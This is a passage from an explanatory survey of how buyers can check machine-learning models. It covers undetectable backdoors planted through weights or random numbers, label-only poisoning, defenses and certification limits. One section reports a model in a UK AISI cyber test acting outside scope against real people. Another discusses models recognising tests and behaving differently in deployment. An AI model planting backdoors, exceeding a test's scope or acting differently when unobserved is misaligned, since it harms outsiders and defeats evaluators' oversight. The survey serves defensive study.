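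The company can plant this backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed training algorithm exactly on the agreed data. A proof of training therefore doesn't rule out the backdoor unless it also covers the randomness. To prevent this tampering, the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or the two parties could generate them together.

In the second construction, unlike the one using signatures, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, and then use it on any other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a class of deep networks. It also reports that an attacker without the key can do better than the key's holder in the cosine construction.

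Training the network further may not help the bank. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers neutralizes small manipulations, but a company that knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor that uses larger manipulations.

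### Backdoors planted through labels alone

These constructions assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the training labels is much weaker. This attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and uses it to label some training examples.

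The proof resembles the argument that one person can play both roles in a PAC verification protocol. A training procedure that installs the trigger rule from labeled examples is a learner for that rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model implements it. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

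Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. When the key was one that cryptographers believe is hard to recover, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs the model's weights and a supply of inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers. A bank that has never seen a backdoored application has no triggers to learn from. The theorem also doesn't restrict a seller who can tamper with the weights, so it helps more against contaminated data than against a dishonest trainer.

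### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 58, a user picks a random number, say 81, and asks the program for 37 + 81 and 58 − 81. The answers are 18 and 77. The user then asks for 18 + 77 and gets 95, which is correct because the 81s cancel.

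All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Without finding out which inputs the program gets wrong, the user can repeat this with 200 random numbers and take the most common result. That result is the right sum with probability above 99%, even if the program is wrong on 37 + 58 itself.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this method to models that predict a number close to a linear function of n inputs. To get a prediction for an input x*, the buyer picks two random points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed on its own over the possible inputs. The model is accurate at most such points, so both predictions are probably good. The buyer extends the straight line through the two predictions to x*, repeats this several times, and takes the median. An attacker who corrupted the model at and around x* has little influence on the result.

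This requires no labeled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function takes on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies errors by a factor of up to about 20n. With n = 100, the model's error must be within 0.00005 on most inputs to keep the corrected prediction's error within 0.1. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is of order (nd²)^d.

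A second method produces a whole clean model. It works when the labels are close to a function whose Fourier coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in size, as with small decision trees. The buyer runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to list its large coefficients, then estimates them again from its own random examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the list is practically always the same whatever the seller did, so the new model does not depend on the seller's choices. For binary labels, "accurate enough" means an error rate of at most (τ/12)², or about 7 in 100,000 when τ = 0.1.

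Both methods assume uniformly distributed inputs, and no method can work efficiently for every distribution. Even an uncorrupted model only gives the buyer answers to membership queries, and Feldman showed in 2009 that such queries don't make agnostic learning easier when the learner has to handle all distributions. The learner can treat its own sample as the entire population, where it has every label, and answer the queries itself. So cleaning a model is in general no easier than training a new one.

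The correction methods also need an equation that relates the answer for one input to the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes how to search for such equations automatically by running a program on random values and fitting formulas to the results. Arithmetic has many such equations, but nobody knows one for loan decisions.

### Certifying exact behavior from examples

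For some tasks, such as adding numbers, a user may want the model to be right on every input. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labeled examples it takes to establish this. It defines a certificate for a function as a set of labeled examples that rules out every other function in a class. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest such set. That set is chosen with full knowledge of the function, so a tester with random examples needs at least as many.

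Their main result concerns threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum reaches a cutoff. If a circuit with s gates and at least two layers computes a function, certifying that function among circuits with s + 1 gates can take 2^n examples, where n is the number of input bits. For n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ examples. The extra gate can recognize one input pattern and force the wrong output on it. Each of the 2^n patterns gives a different faulty circuit, and one labeled example can rule out only one of them.

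The size of a certificate can depend heavily on the size of the class. Some of these functions have certificates of polynomial size among circuits with s gates, but need exponentially many examples if the class allows one more gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In their theorem, the larger class allows one more attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the input, and six more numbers in the network's internal state at each position.

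If the user tolerates a fixed error rate ε, certificates become small again, because on the order of log|H|/ε well-chosen examples are enough, where |H| is the number of functions in the class. But with n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the model could still be wrong on about 10²⁸ inputs. If the user allows only polynomially many mistakes, certificates become exponentially large again.

Ordinary training also produces models with such isolated errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two 10-bit numbers was correct, and none made a mistake in extensive checks. On a held-out set of about 3.1 million examples, 10 of the 150 made errors, typically about five each, and no two were wrong on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten, but a tester who samples at random needs 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the set, for a 95% chance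 of catching every faulty model.

With 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150 models made errors. Concentrating tests on the kinds of example where errors were most common helped, but one faulty model made no errors on any of those kinds. These results apply to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that access to a model's intermediate computations could make errors easier to find.

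### Models that recognize a test

The fourth assumption, that a model acts the same when tested as when deployed, matters most for systems that can do harm. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, this is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 35% under those conditions.

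In October 2026, AISI published a study of what had gone wrong. It found that newer Claude models behaved better but also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the improvement, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

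The guarantee assumes that the verifier's examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use. A model that recognizes tests is still a single fixed hypothesis h, so the definition of loss still applies to it. But if the model can tell test inputs from real ones, the two must follow different distributions, so the assumption fails and the loss measured on test inputs may not hold for real ones. AISI's finding doesn't prove that the newer models would behave worse outside a test, because a model can recognize a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

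A model that recognizes tests can act harmfully much more often in use than in testing. Suppose it acts harmfully in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others, and that it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. The measured rate is then 0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 10% = 2.8%, but the rate in use is 0.05 · 1% + 0.95 · 10% = 9.55%. A larger test sample gives a more precise estimate of the 2.8% but no information about the 9.55%. Protocols with a prover have the same limitation, because the verifier checks the prover's evidence against the same sample.

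A hospital can avoid this problem by testing a diagnostic model on real patients' records, which resemble those it will process in use. Such testing is harder for a system that acts in the world, because a fully realistic test can cause real damage. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Removing internet access protects outsiders but may also make it easier for a model to recognize the test.

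### Records of how a model was trained

If tests of the finished model leave gaps, a buyer can also ask how the seller made it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records a training run as it happens. At every step, the system multiplies the model's weights by a fixed set of vectors to produce a short fingerprint. It adds the fingerprint to a signed chain of records, along with hashes of the training data and the other numbers the training algorithm carries from step to step. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that they followed the declared algorithm.

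The fingerprints make small changes hard to hide, because changing only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to involve many weights, so it is easier to catch when the system repeats the step. For a language model with 2 billion parameters, recording took at most 1.19 times as long and 1.11 times as much memory as ordinary training. Full cryptographic proofs of training are far slower, even for small image networks.

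Part of this speed comes from a weaker security assumption. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate a disguised program that the fast version runs on the trainer's own computer. Repeating only some steps also limits what the system can catch. If the trainer falsifies 300 steps and the system repeats 1% of all steps, that check alone misses every false step about 5% of the time. If only one step is false, it misses it 99% of the time.

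A user can query the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. This supports claims about a model's scores, because a high score means little if the model was trained on the test questions. Even when the seller keeps the training data private, the system can still protect against the undeclared use of test questions.

The record doesn't measure how good the model is. Abbe and Sandon's network could only guess on new images, yet its record could have been flawless. The record also doesn't rule out every backdoor. It starts from the initial weights, so if a dishonest trainer chose those weights, the model could contain a backdoor like the one based on cosines even if every later step was correct.

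Analyzing training can support some claims about performance. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) compute how much replacing a few training examples could change a trained model's loss. From this, they derive a bound on the expected difference between the model's loss on its training data and on new data. They apply the method to problems as large as training the final layer of a classifier built on a language model. The bound is again on an average over the training distribution, so it doesn't cover rare groups or inputs an attacker chooses.

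### Models that prove their answers

For some tasks, a user can ask for a proof of each answer instead of a guarantee about the model. Suppose a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, along with the equation 12 = 1 · 84 − 2 · 36. The user checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides the right-hand side, so no common divisor can exceed 12.

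A self-proving model learns to give such proofs, or to respond to a verifier's queries in an interactive proof. The verifier is a fixed algorithm whose soundness holds for every input, including rare ones and ones an attacker chose. If a backdoor made the model output 6, the verifier would still reject it, except with the small probability of error that interactive proofs allow. The model's success rate at producing proofs is still an average. If it fails to prove 5% of its answers, the user gets no answer in those cases rather than a wrong one.

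This works only when a verifier for the task exists. Mathematical problems and programs with a precise specification often have one. Medical diagnosis doesn't, because nothing the model writes can prove that a particular patient is ill.

### Learned verifiers for reasoning

Language models usually explain their reasoning in ordinary language, which no fixed algorithm can check reliably. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier that reads a solution step by step and finds the first mistake. They assume a perfect verifier exists in some known class H. The number of examples needed depends on the guarantee the user wants.

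The weakest guarantee is that the verifier is right about a random solution with probability at least 1 − ε. If the class of verifiers H is finite, learning such a verifier takes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε solutions, each labeled with its first mistake, if any. With a million verifiers in H and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 340 solutions.

Such a verifier is unsafe if a model can keep trying until the verifier accepts. If it accepts 1% of faulty solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent faulty attempts is 63%. The true risk may be higher, because a model that revises its work in response to rejections soon produces solutions unlike those in the training data.

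Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of verifier, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, however many the model generates. The table gives the number of training examples for a class of a million verifiers. The last two rows omit constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

| Guarantee | Training data | Order of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right about most random solutions | solutions labeled with their first mistake | about 340 |
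| On most problems, accepts the reference solutions and nothing faulty | problems with all of their few reference solutions | log\|H\|, or 14 |
| Never accepts a faulty solution, and accepts most correct ones on most problems | problems with one random correct solution each | \|H\|, or 1 million |

The setting in the second row needs few examples because the training data include every solution that the verifier has to accept. In the third row, a problem may have many correct solutions, and the learner sees only one of them. To be safe, it accepts a step only if every verifier consistent with the data accepts it. In the worst case, it needs on the order of |H| examples before it accepts enough correct solutions. Classes with a suitable structure need far fewer, roughly in proportion to their VC dimension.

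The second guarantee is still an average over problems, so an attacker who can choose the problem may find one of the few on which the verifier fails. The third guarantee doesn't have this gap, but it depends entirely on the assumption that H contains a perfect verifier.

### Language models as their own checkers

Another option is to have a language model check answers itself, since models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this gap for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They asked the models to state each fact and to judge correct and incorrect versions of it.

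The models consistently learned to recognize the facts before they could state them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training continued on unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading commercial models. These models could both state and recognize recent values of widely reported figures such as share prices, but they never became reliable at both for winning lottery numbers, which few sources repeat.

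A checker's accuracy score can be misleading. If 10% of the answers users propose are wrong, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore count only accuracy above what a checker would get by always giving the same reply, and in their controlled experiments they weight correct and incorrect answers equally.

A good average score can hide a systematic failure. When the researchers trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but often still accepted the old one as correct. Nothing in the new training data indicated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave this out too. A user who asked such a model whether a drug is still the recommended treatment could get "yes" for both the old drug and its replacement.
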